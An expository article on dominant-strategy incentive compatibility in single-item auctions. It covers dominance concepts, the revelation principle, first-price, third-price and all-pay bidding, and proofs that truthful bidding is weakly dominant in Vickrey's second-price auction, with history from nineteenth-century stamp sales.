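# Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility in single-item auctions: when bidding your true value is always best

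## Known values, bids and dominant strategies

An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) when a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can never do better than bid that amount, whatever the other bidders do. Economists and computer scientists also call such an auction strategy-proof or truthful. The idea is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired result, such as the item going to the person who values it most, and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce it. The best-known example is the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The more familiar sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is not DSIC.

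A bidder in a DSIC auction has no reason to study her rivals. How safely the seller can treat bids as true values depends on whether some untruthful bid would always do just as well as the truthful one, which many definitions don't specify.

### The model

A seller has one item and faces n bidders. Bidder i has a value vᵢ, the most she would pay for the item. She knows this value, and nothing the other bidders know would change it. *Mechanism Design*, a pair of dissertation chapters on the subject, includes a case that violates the assumption about other bidders' knowledge, in which one bidder at an art sale privately knows that the painting is a forgery and the others would want to know this too. Sales of oil tracts raise the same difficulty and need a different analysis.

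Each bidder sends the seller a sealed bid bᵢ, a number of zero or more that may or may not equal vᵢ. Write b for the full list of bids and b₋ᵢ for the list with bidder i's own bid taken out; b₋ᵢ is the rival bid profile. Before the bidding, the seller announces two functions of b. The allocation rule xᵢ(b) equals 1 if bidder i gets the item and 0 if she does not, or a probability in between if the seller uses a lottery. Over all bidders these numbers add up to at most 1, and to less when the seller may keep the item. The payment rule pᵢ(b) fixes what bidder i pays. Her utility is

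uᵢ(b) = vᵢ · xᵢ(b) − pᵢ(b),

so a winner gets her value minus her payment, and a loser who pays nothing gets zero. Goldner (2023), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, first writes utility with payments by the winner only, then has to generalise it to cover the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids as well. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions all give the item to the highest bidder. They differ only in the payment rule, and that is enough to change how a sensible person should bid.

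The formula is based on three assumptions about the bidder. She cares only about her own item and money, not what others win or pay. A dollar is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor, and she judges random outcomes only by their average payoff.

### Three kinds of dominance

A bidder whose value is 10 faces a single rival under Vickrey's rule. The table shows her utility from five ways of bidding against each of four possible rival bids. In the last row, she sends her bid of 10 by a courier who charges her 1.

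| Her bid | Rival bids 4 | Rival bids 8 | Rival bids 11 | Rival bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 10, by courier | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

One strategy *strictly dominates* another when it does better against every rival bid. Bidding 10 without the courier strictly dominates bidding 10 with him. One strategy *weakly dominates* another when it never does worse and does better against at least one rival bid. In the table, 10 weakly dominates 6 because it does better when the rival bids 8, and it weakly dominates 12 because it does better when the rival bids 11. One strategy *very weakly dominates* another when it never does worse. Bids of 9 and 10 very weakly dominate each other because their rows are identical. A strategy is dominant in any of these senses when it dominates every other available strategy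 in that sense.

The tie between 9 and 10 arises only because the table has just four columns. If the rival bids 9.50, the bid of 10 wins with a gain of 0.50, while the bid of 9 loses. So the kind of dominance that holds can depend on which rival bids the rules allow.

Strict dominance is the strongest kind of dominance. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a suspect serves less time by confessing whether or not his partner confesses. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, few interesting strategic situations have strictly dominant strategies, but weak dominance is more common, for instance in well-designed auctions. In the last column of the table, where the rival bids 50, all the reasonable bids lose and earn zero. In any auction that sells to the highest bidder and charges losers nothing, no bid can strictly dominate another, because any two bids both earn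 zero when a rival bids more than either.

Because of these ties, the second-price auction has bad equilibria alongside the truthful one, as Escudé and Sinander (2018) point out in *Strictly strategy-proof auctions*. If one bidder bids more than the item could be worth to anyone and all the others bid zero, no bidder can gain by changing their bid, and the item may go to someone who values it little. If truthful bidding were strictly dominant, such equilibria could not exist.

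They also show that a seller can make truthful bidding strictly dominant with only a small change to the auction. With values between 0 and 1, truthful bidding is strictly dominant exactly when each bidder's chance of winning rises strictly with her own bid and the payments follow a matching formula. An ordinary auction fails this test because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a single bid and is flat everywhere else. The seller can fix this by running the auction as usual with probability 1 − δ and, with small probability δ, holding a lottery that bidder i wins with probability (bᵢ + 1) / Σⱼ(bⱼ + 1), where the sum is over all bidders. With the payments adjusted to fit, this method can approximate any DSIC rule as closely as the seller likes while making truthful bidding strictly dominant.

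This incentive is very weak, though. Suppose the lottery replaces a second-price auction one time in a hundred and the only rival has bid 0.9. By Escudé and Sinander's formula, a bidder with value 0.6 who bids 0.4 gives up about 0.00003, or about $34 if 1 stands for $1 million. That loss makes truthful bidding strictly better in theory, but it seems unlikely to sway a bidder who was already inclined to shade her bid.

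### The inequality and its quantifiers

An auction is DSIC if, for every bidder i, every value vᵢ, every rival bid profile b₋ᵢ and every alternative bid z,

vᵢ · xᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ · xᵢ(z, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(z, b₋ᵢ).

The left side is her utility when she bids her value, and the right side is her utility when she bids z. vᵢ still multiplies the allocation on the right because changing her bid doesn't change what the item is worth to her.

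The first-price auction violates the inequality, but it would pass if almost any part of the condition were relaxed. If the inequality had to hold only for some values, the auction would pass because a bidder with value 0 can do no better than bid 0. That weaker condition would not help a seller who does not know the values. The auction fails because of bids below the bidder's value, so it would also pass if the condition considered only bids above her value, which either lose or win at a price that is too high.

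Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires that bidding one's true value be a dominant strategy for every bidder. If bidder 1 pays her rival's bid when she wins, but bidder 2 pays his own bid when he wins, then bidder 1 should bid her value and bidder 2 should bid below his. The item will then sometimes go to the bidder who values it less.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the condition on rival bid profiles. In a first-price auction, a good reply is to bid just above the highest rival bid when that is below one's value, so the right bid changes with the profile. The DSIC inequality requires the single bid vᵢ to be a best reply to every profile. *Mechanism Design* explains that telling the truth therefore stays optimal even if the bidder already knows what the others have reported.

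Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) requires truthful bidding to be best against every profile of rival bids, including profiles that no sensible rivals would produce. Suppose everyone knows that no bidder values the item at more than a million dollars, and the seller runs a second-price auction with an added clause that gives the item free to the lowest bidder if any bid exceeds a million. Truthful bidding is still best against sensible rivals, and a bidder who triggers the clause herself only hands the item to somebody else. But if a rival is foolish enough to bid two million, the best bid is zero. A bidder in this auction therefore has to judge how likely a foolish rival is, which she would not have to do if the auction were DSIC. Börgers and Li (2018) write that participants in dominant-strategy mechanisms need not think about one another's motives or rationality at all.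 Goldner adds that a bidder in a second-price auction does not need to know how many others there are.

Nothing in the inequality stops other bids from doing equally well. A seller who ignores the bids and keeps the item satisfies it, because every bid earns zero. To exclude such cases one needs the strictness requirement: for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every bid z other than vᵢ, there is at least one rival bid profile b₋ᵢ for which

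vᵢ · xᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) > vᵢ · xᵢ(z, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(z, b₋ᵢ).

The profile may differ for each z. In the example with value 10, bidding 6 does worse than bidding 10 against a rival bid of 8, bidding 12 does worse against a rival bid of 11, and bidding 9 does worse against a rival bid such as 9.50. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant in an auction that meets both conditions and very weakly dominant in one that meets only the inequality. Some common selling rules, including posted prices, can meet only the inequality.

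### What different authors mean by DSIC

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, so a reader who moves between sources can easily think a theorem is stronger than it is.

Most formal definitions give only the inequality. Goldner uses it, as do Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024) in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, a study of the auctions that blockchains use to select transactions. *Mechanism Design* also gives the inequality but, unusually, adds that none of the comparisons has to be strict, so the concept should be called very weak dominance. Börgers and Li make a similar point in a footnote, where they explain that people in mechanism design call a strategy dominant if it is optimal regardless of what others do, which differs slightly from the weakly and strictly dominant strategies of game theory.

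Other authors say "weakly dominant" but use the weaker formula. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) defines a DSIC mechanism as one in which truthful bidding is weakly dominant, but its definition of weak dominance requires only that a strategy be "at least as good as" the alternatives, not that it ever do better. Escudé and Sinander likewise describe ordinary strategy-proofness in terms of weakly dominant strategies and formalise it with the inequality alone. This mismatch causes no errors in their own proofs, but it causes trouble when someone combines the phrase from one paper with the game-theory definition from another.

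Another group of sources, mostly teaching material, adds a guarantee that truthful bidders never lose money. Lecture notes from McGill University's *COMP/MATH 533* include this guarantee, stated as non-negative utility, in their account of DSIC. The blogger aceofgreens, in *A World of Auctions*, makes it part of the definition, but then summarizes DSIC as meaning that truthful bidding is best if the others are truthful, which is a weaker condition. Goldner and the slides for University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mechanism Design with Money* treat the no-loss guarantee as a separate property, individual rationality.

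Incentive compatibility and the guarantee that truthful bidders never lose money are better treated as separate conditions, because neither implies the other. If a second-price auction charges every bidder an entry fee of 5, bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy once the fee is paid, but every loser is out 5. In a first-price auction, a truthful bidder never loses money but could do better by bidding below their true value.

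Even the term "very weak dominance" is ambiguous. *Very weakly dominant strategies* (*Mathematical Social Sciences*, 2024) introduces a new concept under that name, for games whose weakly dominant strategies look unappealing. The concept is stronger than Nash equilibrium and weaker than ordinary weak dominance.

From here on, DSIC means only the inequality. "Weakly dominant" means the inequality plus the strictness requirement. Individual rationality is a separate condition.

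### Truthful on average

A weaker property replaces "every rival bid profile" with an average. Suppose the bidders' values come independently from distributions that everyone knows. An auction is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every alternative bid z,

E[vᵢ · xᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[vᵢ · xᵢ(z, v₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(z, v₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over the rivals' values. The rivals' bids b₋ᵢ have given way to their values v₋ᵢ, because the definition assumes that the others bid truthfully. Every DSIC auction has this property: an inequality that holds at each profile also holds for any average of profiles. Ganesh and colleagues describe the difference as one between a condition that holds pointwise and one that holds in expectation.

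Truthful bidding can be best on average without being a dominant strategy. Consider two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays half of her own bid. Against a truthful rival, a bid of b wins with probability b, so a bidder with value v has an expected gain of b(v − b/2), which is largest at b = v. But if she knew that her rival's bid was below v, she could bid just above it and pay less than she would by bidding v.

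Suppose the bidder has a value of 0.8 and learns that her rival has bid 0.2. Bidding truthfully wins and leaves her 0.4, but a bid of 0.22 also wins and leaves her 0.69, so she benefits from knowing the other bid. If a third bidder of the same kind joins under the same rule, truthful bidding is no longer best even on average. The chance of winning falls to b², the expected utility becomes b²(v − b/2), and the best bid is 4v/3 as long as that does not exceed 1. A bidder with value 0.6 should then bid 0.8.

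### The revelation principle

The half-price rule is a first-price auction in which the seller halves each bid on the bidder's behalf. In the equilibrium that Nedelec and colleagues give for a first-price auction with n bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder bids (n − 1)/n times her value, which is half her value when there are two bidders. Because the seller does the halving, the two bidders can report their values instead of shading their bids.

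The revelation principle also holds for dominant strategies, with no assumption about how values are distributed. Suppose that in some selling procedure, which may have several rounds or use messages that are not numbers, each bidder i has a strategy sᵢ(vᵢ) for every possible value vᵢ that is never worse than any alternative, whatever the others do. Then there is a DSIC sealed-bid auction that, for each list of values, gives the item to the same person and charges the same payments as the original procedure.

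The proof constructs that auction by having the seller collect bids b₁, …, bₙ, play the strategies s₁(b₁), …, sₙ(bₙ) in the original procedure and carry out the result. Suppose bidder i has value vᵢ and the rival bids are fixed at any profile. If she bids vᵢ, the seller plays sᵢ(vᵢ) for her. If she bids z, the seller plays sᵢ(z) against the same rival strategies. In the original procedure, sᵢ(vᵢ) was at least as good for her as sᵢ(z), whatever the rivals did. So bidding z cannot give her a higher payoff than bidding vᵢ, which is the DSIC inequality.

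*Mechanism Design* credits the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and to several economists later that decade. It compares the added layer to the proxy agents that bid for customers on eBay. Ganesh and colleagues call this layer a "strategizing service". A bidder who lies to the service only makes it bid badly on their behalf.

Because of the revelation principle, we can find out what any single-item auction can achieve in dominant strategies by studying only sealed-bid rules that satisfy one inequality. The principle is about outcomes, however, and it applies only if bidders find their dominant strategies in both the original auction and its sealed-bid equivalent, which real people may not do equally well.

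It also fails to preserve strictness. Escudé and Sinander give a degenerate counterexample, a mechanism in which each participant has a single action and nothing happens. That action is strictly dominant because there are no others, but if participants report values instead, every report does equally well. The same problem arises with a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price of 10. For a buyer with value 12, "yes" is strictly better than "no". If she reports a value instead, 12 and 15 both amount to "yes", so the truthful report is no longer the only best one.

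## The first-price auction, where truthful bidding fails

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Sealed tenders usually work this way. Vickrey's 1961 article *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which began auction theory, mentions their use in construction contracts, property sales and securities underwriting.

A bidder with value 10 who bids 10 earns zero whatever happens. If she wins, she pays 10 for something worth 10 to her, and if she loses, she pays nothing. A bid of 8 also earns zero when a rival bids more than 8, but it earns 2 when all the rivals bid less. So 8 weakly dominates the truthful bid, as does every other positive bid below 10.

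### No bid is dominant

The next table gives her utility from four bids when the highest rival bid is 6 and when it is 9. Bids are in whole cents.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid 6 | Highest rival bid 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 6.01 | 3.99 | 0 |

If a bidder values the item at 10, her best bid is 6.01 when the highest rival bid is 6, and 9.01 when it is 9. Any bid between 0 and 10 is too high when all the rivals bid well below it, and too low when the highest rival bid falls between it and 10. Bids of 10 or more never earn a profit, and a bid of zero loses to any rival who bids a cent. So no bid is even very weakly dominant. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, describe the bidder's problem as a trade-off between the probability of winning and the amount she pays if she wins.

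This also means the seller can't make the auction DSIC by bidding on people's behalf, because the revelation principle requires bidders to have dominant strategies in the original auction.

### The equilibrium bid

Since no bid is best against every possible set of rival bids, economists look for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each bidder has a rule that turns her value into a bid, and no bidder can raise her average gain by switching to another rule while the others keep theirs. Bidding below one's value is called shading, and the equilibrium determines how much each bidder shades.

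Suppose there are n bidders whose values come independently and evenly from the range 0 to 1. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, derive the bid for two bidders, and the same steps work for any number. Guess that everyone uses the same rule s, which rises with value. A bidder with value v can bid as if her value were some other number z. She then wins when all n − 1 rivals have values below z, which happens with probability zⁿ⁻¹, so her average gain is

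g(z) = (v − s(z)) · zⁿ⁻¹.

In equilibrium she must do best at z = v, so the slope of g must be zero there. That gives

(n − 1) · vⁿ⁻¹ = d/dv [s(v) · vⁿ⁻¹],

and integrating both sides gives s(v) · vⁿ⁻¹ = ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ, with no added constant if a bidder with value 0 bids 0. This gives the formula that Nedelec and colleagues state:

s(v) = ((n − 1)/n) · v.

Substituting the rule back into g gives a slope of (n − 1) · zⁿ⁻² · (v − z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above it, so this is a maximum. Bidding more than (n − 1)/n, the highest bid any rival makes, only raises the price.

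The formula sets the equilibrium bid equal to the expected highest rival value, given that this value is below the bidder's own. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a study of auctions among blockchain traders, states this result for any distribution that all the bidders share. A bidder assumes that she has the highest value, because otherwise her bid won't matter, and bids what she expects the second-highest value to be.

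If values run from 0 to 20 instead, bidders still bid the same fraction of their values. A bidder with value 10 bids 5 against one rival, 8 against four and 9 against nine. Her average gain falls from 2.50 to about 0.13 and then to 0.002, mostly because she wins less often.

### What the bidder has to know

To use the formula, she needs to know how many rivals she has, how their values are distributed and how they turn values into bids. A mistake about any of these can be expensive.

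If she believes she has one rival when she has four, she bids 5 instead of 8 and loses about 62% of her average gain. If each bidder's value is distributed like the higher of two even draws from 0 to 20, high values are more common, and the equilibrium bid against one rival rises from 5 to 6.67. The formula is also not the best reply to every way a rival might bid. Suppose values are again single even draws, and her only rival bids his value minus 4, or nothing if his value is below 4. Her best bid is then 3 rather than 5.

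Real bidders depart from the equilibrium. In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran auctions with students at the University of Houston, using randomly assigned values between $0 and $28.30. About 90% of the first-price bids were below value, as theory predicts. But 78% of bids in groups of five, and 61% in groups of ten, were above the equilibrium bid for people who care only about average winnings. Dislike of risk would raise first-price bids in this way, though Kagel and Levin found that it could not account for all their results under other price rules. To bid well against such people, a bidder has to guess their attitudes to risk as well as their values.

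### The Dutch auction

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody calls out and buys at the current price. Vickrey described a mechanised version in the wholesale flower markets of the Netherlands. He called the Dutch auction "isomorphic" to a sealed tender, despite their different formats, because in both the bidder chooses one number, the highest number wins and the winner pays it. A bidder who values the item at 10 and calls out at 10 gains nothing. Waiting for a lower price would increase the gain from winning, but also the risk that someone else calls out first.

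When the price falls to 9, she learns that no rival was willing to call above 9. This raises her chances of winning at 8, 7 or 6 by the same factor, so the price at which she should call does not change. She learns nothing else until somebody has bought the item. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about the winner, who knows only that nobody else has bid higher.

However, laboratory subjects do not treat the two auctions as the same. Kagel and Levin cite 1982 experiments in which the sealed first-price auction raised more money than the Dutch one.

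### Unequal bidders

When all the bidders' values come from the same distribution, shading does little harm to the allocation, because everyone shades by the same rule and the bidder with the highest value still bids the most. For n bidders with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Vickrey calculated an average price of (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is the same average as in an ascending auction, but the first-price auction's price varies less from sale to sale.

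Vickrey's objection concerned bidders who differ in ways the others can see. Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.6. For the item always to go to the higher value, both must bid the same amount at any value they could both have. Vickrey showed that in equilibrium each must then bid half her value. The second bidder would never bid more than 0.3, so the first would cut all her higher bids to 0.3, and the second would be tempted to bid slightly more. So no equilibrium in this auction always gives the item to the person who values it more.

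*Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions* (Kaplan and Zamir, 2007) solves the general case of two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed over different ranges, which Vickrey could not solve. In one example, the seller sets a minimum bid of 2, Ann's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, and Ben's between 3 and 4. In equilibrium, Ann bids v/2 + 1 if her value v is at least 2, and Ben bids v/2 + 1/2, where v is his own value. Ben's bids are then uniformly distributed between 2 and 2.5, so Ann's chance of winning with a bid b in that range is proportional to b − 2. Her expected profit is proportional to (v − b)(b − 2), which is largest at b = v/2 + 1. The same reasoning confirms Ben's rule.

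Ann bids 2.50 when her value is 3, which beats the 2.25 that Ben bids when his value is 3.5. Ben never values the item less than Ann does, yet by these formulas she wins it one time in six. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that the weaker bidder shades less because she faces stiffer competition than she would from an equal, while the stronger bidder can shade more.

Vickrey fully solved a case in which everyone knows one bidder's value. That bidder has to randomise, because the other bidder could narrowly beat any fixed bid. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, work through a version in which the known value is 1 and the other is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bidder whose value is 0.75 bids 0.67 and wins about 55% of the time.

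Jin and Lu proved that, with independent values, the winner's value in equilibrium averages at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of the highest value, however many bidders there are and however their values are distributed. No better guarantee is possible. *An efficiency ordering of k-price auctions under complete information* (Goel and Zeidel, 2025) shows that if bidders know one another's values, nobody randomises and ties go to the higher value, only the bidder with the highest value can win a first-price auction in equilibrium. Both results assume that bidders reach equilibrium, and Vickrey also expected misallocation when they are not sophisticated enough to find it.

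### The cost of appraising the market

Even a bidder who calculates correctly needs information about her rivals. Vickrey pointed out that she must appraise the item for herself and then estimate what it is worth to the others and how they will bid. These are nearly the same task for wholesalers who will resell in the same retail market. But when bidders want the item for different purposes, or will sell it in different regions, the second task takes a good deal of extra research. This research serves only to improve the bid, and if some bidders do it less thoroughly than others, the item is more likely to go to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Vickrey considered avoiding this effort one of the main advantages of his second-price auction.

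### All-pay and third-price rules

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid. A truthful bidder with value 10 gets zero if she wins and loses 10 if she doesn't, so a bid of zero weakly dominates the truthful one. Her best reply is again to bid just above the highest rival bid, or zero if that bid is 10 or more, so no bid is dominant. *Winner's bliss* (2026) gives a general formula for the equilibrium bid. For n bidders with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it reduces to ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ for a bidder with value v, which is the first-price bid multiplied by the chance of winning.

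In all these auctions the winner's own bid sets her price, but truthful bidding can also fail when it does not, as in the third-price auction. There the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, so raising a winning bid does not change her price.

The third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, has no dominant bid either. Suppose a bidder with value 10 faces rival bids of 12 and 6. If she bids 10 or less, she loses and earns zero. If she bids 13, she wins, pays 6 and gains 4. But against rival bids of 12 and 11, a bid of 13 wins at a price of 11 and loses her 1. Any bid above 10 makes a loss when both rivals bid between 10 and that bid. This failure does not depend on bidders seeing one another's bids, because the DSIC inequality must hold for every profile of rival bids. *Meeting 01.12.2023* (2023), a set of course notes on the third-price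 auction, leaves that question open.

Vickrey remarked that third-price bidders would bid somewhat above their values, risking a "Pyrrhic victory" for the chance of a cheap win like the one at 6. Kagel and Levin explain why some overbidding is profitable in equilibrium. Bidding slightly above one's value matters only if the highest rival bid falls between that value and the bid. The second-highest rival bid, which sets the price, is then almost certainly below one's value, since two rival bids would rarely fall in so small a gap.

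Wolfstetter's *Third- and Higher-Price Auctions* gives a formula for auctions in which the winner pays the k-th highest bid. If there are n bidders and their values are spread evenly upwards from zero, each bids (n − 1)/(n − k + 1) times her value in equilibrium. With k = 1 this is the first-price formula. The factor equals 1, so that bidders bid their true values, only when k = 2. With k = 3, a bidder with value 10 bids 13.33 among five bidders and 11.25 among ten, so more competition lowers her bid.

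Kagel and Levin say the third-price auction exists only in laboratories. The students in their experiment bid much as theory predicts, with about 90% of bids above value in the smaller groups and 85% in the larger ones.

In the example with rival bids of 12 and 6, the bidder had to bid more than 12 to win, but the price was only 6. Her value was between 6 and 12, so she wanted the item at that price, but a truthful bid would lose.

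## The second-price auction, where truthful bidding is weakly dominant

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest of the other bids, so the price equals the bid she has to beat. A bidder therefore wins only when her bid is at least as high as the price. Under the third-price rule, the price is lower than the bid she has to beat.

Vickrey found this rule while looking for a sealed-bid counterpart to the ascending auction. In an ascending auction, bidding stops at about the second-highest value, because only the person who values the item most is willing to go higher. Ordinary sealed tenders work like a Dutch auction and don't reliably give this result, so he proposed setting the price at the second-highest bid instead of the highest.

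He argued that a bidder should bid her full value, the price at which she wouldn't care whether she got the item or not. Bidding less can only reduce her chance of winning at a price she would have been willing to pay. It cannot, "collusion aside", change the price she pays if she wins. Bidding more does raise her chance of winning, but only in cases where the price is more than the item is worth to her.

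Vickrey also adapted the rule to the Dutch flower clock. The first bidder to press a button would become the buyer, but there would be no signal of this, and the price would keep falling until a second bidder pressed. The clock would then stop and show the price the buyer would pay. Vickrey admitted that bidders might find it harder to time their presses.

### Stamp auctions

Stamp dealers were already using the second-price auction in the nineteenth century, although economists long credited Vickrey with inventing it. Lucking-Reiley traced its history in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (2000) after he came across a website that sold Civil War memorabilia this way. The owner told him it was standard in the trade.

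The second-price auction grew out of bidding by post. In 1878 the New York dealer William P. Brown invited out-of-town collectors to send in the highest prices they would pay, and promised that the auctioneers would bid for them as if they were in the room. If two collectors sent bids of 20 and 25 cents, the auctioneer would open at 21 cents, and the higher bidder would get the stamps at that price unless somebody in the room bid more.

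In 1893 the firm of Wainwright & Lewis, in Northampton, Massachusetts, held an auction entirely by mail. It sold each lot to the highest bidder for one to ten cents more than the second-highest bid, and advertised this as a "genuine AUCTION sale". Lucking-Reiley found no earlier second-price sale run entirely by sealed bids. Brown adopted the rule in 1897 and explained it with an example in which three collectors offer $1.60, $2 and $10 for a lot. The third collector gets it for $2.10, the lowest price at which he could have won it if all three had been bidding in person.

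The extra ten cents makes this rule slightly different from Vickrey's. A collector who valued the lot at $2.05, outbid a rival's $2 and paid the full advance would lose five cents. The difference hardly matters when the increments are small, and the dealers understood the main point. In 1907 the Toledo Stamp Company assured customers that if they bid too high, it would buy for them at a small advance over the next bid. Herbert Trenchard, who collects stamp-sale catalogues, estimates that several hundred firms had held second-price sales by post before Vickrey's article appeared.

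Lucking-Reiley also mentions an even earlier relative of the rule, from 1797, when Goethe set a secret minimum price for a manuscript and had a publisher bid against it to get him to reveal what he was willing to pay. The plan failed because Goethe's agent did not follow the procedure.

### No other bid does better

To prove the DSIC inequality, let v be the bidder's value and p the highest rival bid. The lower rival bids affect neither whether she wins nor what she pays, so p is the only rival bid that matters to her.

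Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of lecture notes, fixes the highest competing bid p and plots a bidder's utility against her own bid. The graph is a single step. If she bids below p, she loses and earns 0. If she bids above p, she wins and earns v − p, where v is her value for the item. Her bid therefore affects whether she wins but not how much she earns from winning.

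If she bids exactly p, she ties, and the seller's tie-breaking rule gives her the item with some probability q. A tied winner also pays p, so her expected utility is q(v − p). There are three cases.

- If p is less than v, the truthful bid wins and earns v − p, which is positive. Any other bid earns v − p, q(v − p) or 0, and none of these is larger.
- If p is greater than v, the truthful bid loses and earns 0. Any other bid earns 0, q(v − p) or v − p, and the last two are never positive.
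- If p equals v, every bid earns 0, because a winner pays exactly what the item is worth to her.

So whatever the bidder's value and the rivals' bids, no bid does better than the truthful one, and the auction is DSIC. The proof holds for any probability q, so the seller can break ties by coin flip, by alphabetical order or in favour of the earliest bid.

The next table compares a bidder's truthful bid of 10 with bids of 7 and 13. She has one rival, and a coin toss settles ties.

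| Highest rival bid p | She bids 7 | She bids 10 | She bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 7 does worse than bidding 10 when the rival bids at least 7 and less than 10, because she then loses an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Bidding 13 does worse than bidding 10 when the rival bids more than 10 and no more than 13, because she may then win and pay more than the item is worth to her. Against any other rival bid, all three bids do equally well.

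### Every other bid sometimes does worse

The strictness requirement needs a separate proof. For any bid z other than v, suppose that one rival bids halfway between v and z, at p = (v + z)/2, and the others bid zero.

If z < v, then z < p < v, so bidding v wins and earns v − p = (v − z)/2, while bidding z loses and earns 0. If z > v, then v < p < z, so bidding v loses and earns 0, while bidding z wins and earns v − p = −(z − v)/2. In both cases, bidding z instead of v lowers her payoff by |z − v|/2.

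A bidder who values the item at 10 but bids 7 forgoes a profit of 1.50 if the highest rival bid is 8.50, and 2.99 if it is 7.01. The forgone profit can be arbitrarily close to the difference between her value and her bid, but can never exceed it.

The average loss can be much smaller. Suppose the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20. A bidder with value 10 who bids 9 does worse than if she had bid 10 only when the rival bids between 9 and 10, which reduces her expected gain of 2.50 by 0.025.

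The construction also assumes that rivals can bid any amount. If bids must be in whole cents, no rival can bid between 9.99 and 10. Bidding 10 still does strictly better than bidding 9.99 if a coin toss settles ties, because against a rival bid of 9.99 it wins for certain instead of half the time. But if the seller always broke ties in this bidder's favour, 9.99 would do as well as 10 against every rival bid.

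When rivals can bid any amount, truthful bidding meets both conditions, so it is weakly dominant. No other bid is even very weakly dominant, because each does worse than the truthful bid against some profile of rival bids.

### Risk and beliefs

The proof compares bids separately for each profile of rival bids, so it does not use the probability of any profile. Mistaken beliefs about the number of rivals or their values can cost a bidder money in a first-price auction, but they do not change her best bid in a second-price auction.

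Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either. For each p, her bid determines whether she gets the item at that price or goes without, and anyone who prefers a gain to nothing and nothing to a loss will make the same choice. In a first-price auction, by contrast, a bidder who dislikes risk bids more, because she accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. A dollar also doesn't have to be worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor, as long as v is the price at which she is indifferent between getting the item and going without, as in Vickrey's definition.

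The proof still assumes that the bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays. Someone who values the item at 6 and would enjoy making a rival pay more could bid 9 if she were confident that the rival would bid 10. She would lose whether she bid 6 or 9, but bidding 9 would make the rival pay 3 more.

### Equilibria with untruthful bids

Weak dominance does not rule out the equilibria that Escudé and Sinander point out, in which someone other than the highest-value bidder can win. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6, and each knows the other's value. Bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids 15. Bidder 2 gets the item for nothing and gains 6, the most he could gain. Bidder 1 could win only by bidding at least 15, and she would then pay 15 for an item she values at 10. So neither can gain by changing their bid, even though bidder 1 values the item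 at 4 more than bidder 2 does and the seller receives nothing.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, map all the equilibria of this two-bidder auction. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6. Any pair of bids in which bidder 2 bids more than 10 and bidder 1 bids less than 6 is an equilibrium, and bidder 2 wins. In many other equilibria bidder 1 wins, as she should, but the price can be anything from 0 to 10. For example, if she bids 10 and bidder 2 bids 9.50, she pays 9.50 instead of the 6 she would pay if both were truthful.

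The bad equilibria are usually dismissed because they require weakly dominated bids. Bidding 10 instead of 0 would cost bidder 1 nothing when bidder 2 bids 15, and she would gain if he bid less than 10. Bidder 2 gains nothing by bidding 15 instead of 6 when bidder 1 bids 0, but he would lose 8 if she bid 14. If each bidder sees even a small chance that the other will make a bid that changes which choice is better, both should switch to their true values. Truthful bidding is the only equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated bid.

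This argument depends on the bidders having some doubt about each other. Bidder 2 would like bidder 1 to be certain that he will bid 15, and if she is certain, she has no reason to bid more than zero. Because her truthful bid is weakly dominant, it never does worse than any other bid, but against a bid of 15 it does no better than a bid of zero.

### Requiring every equilibrium to give the right outcome

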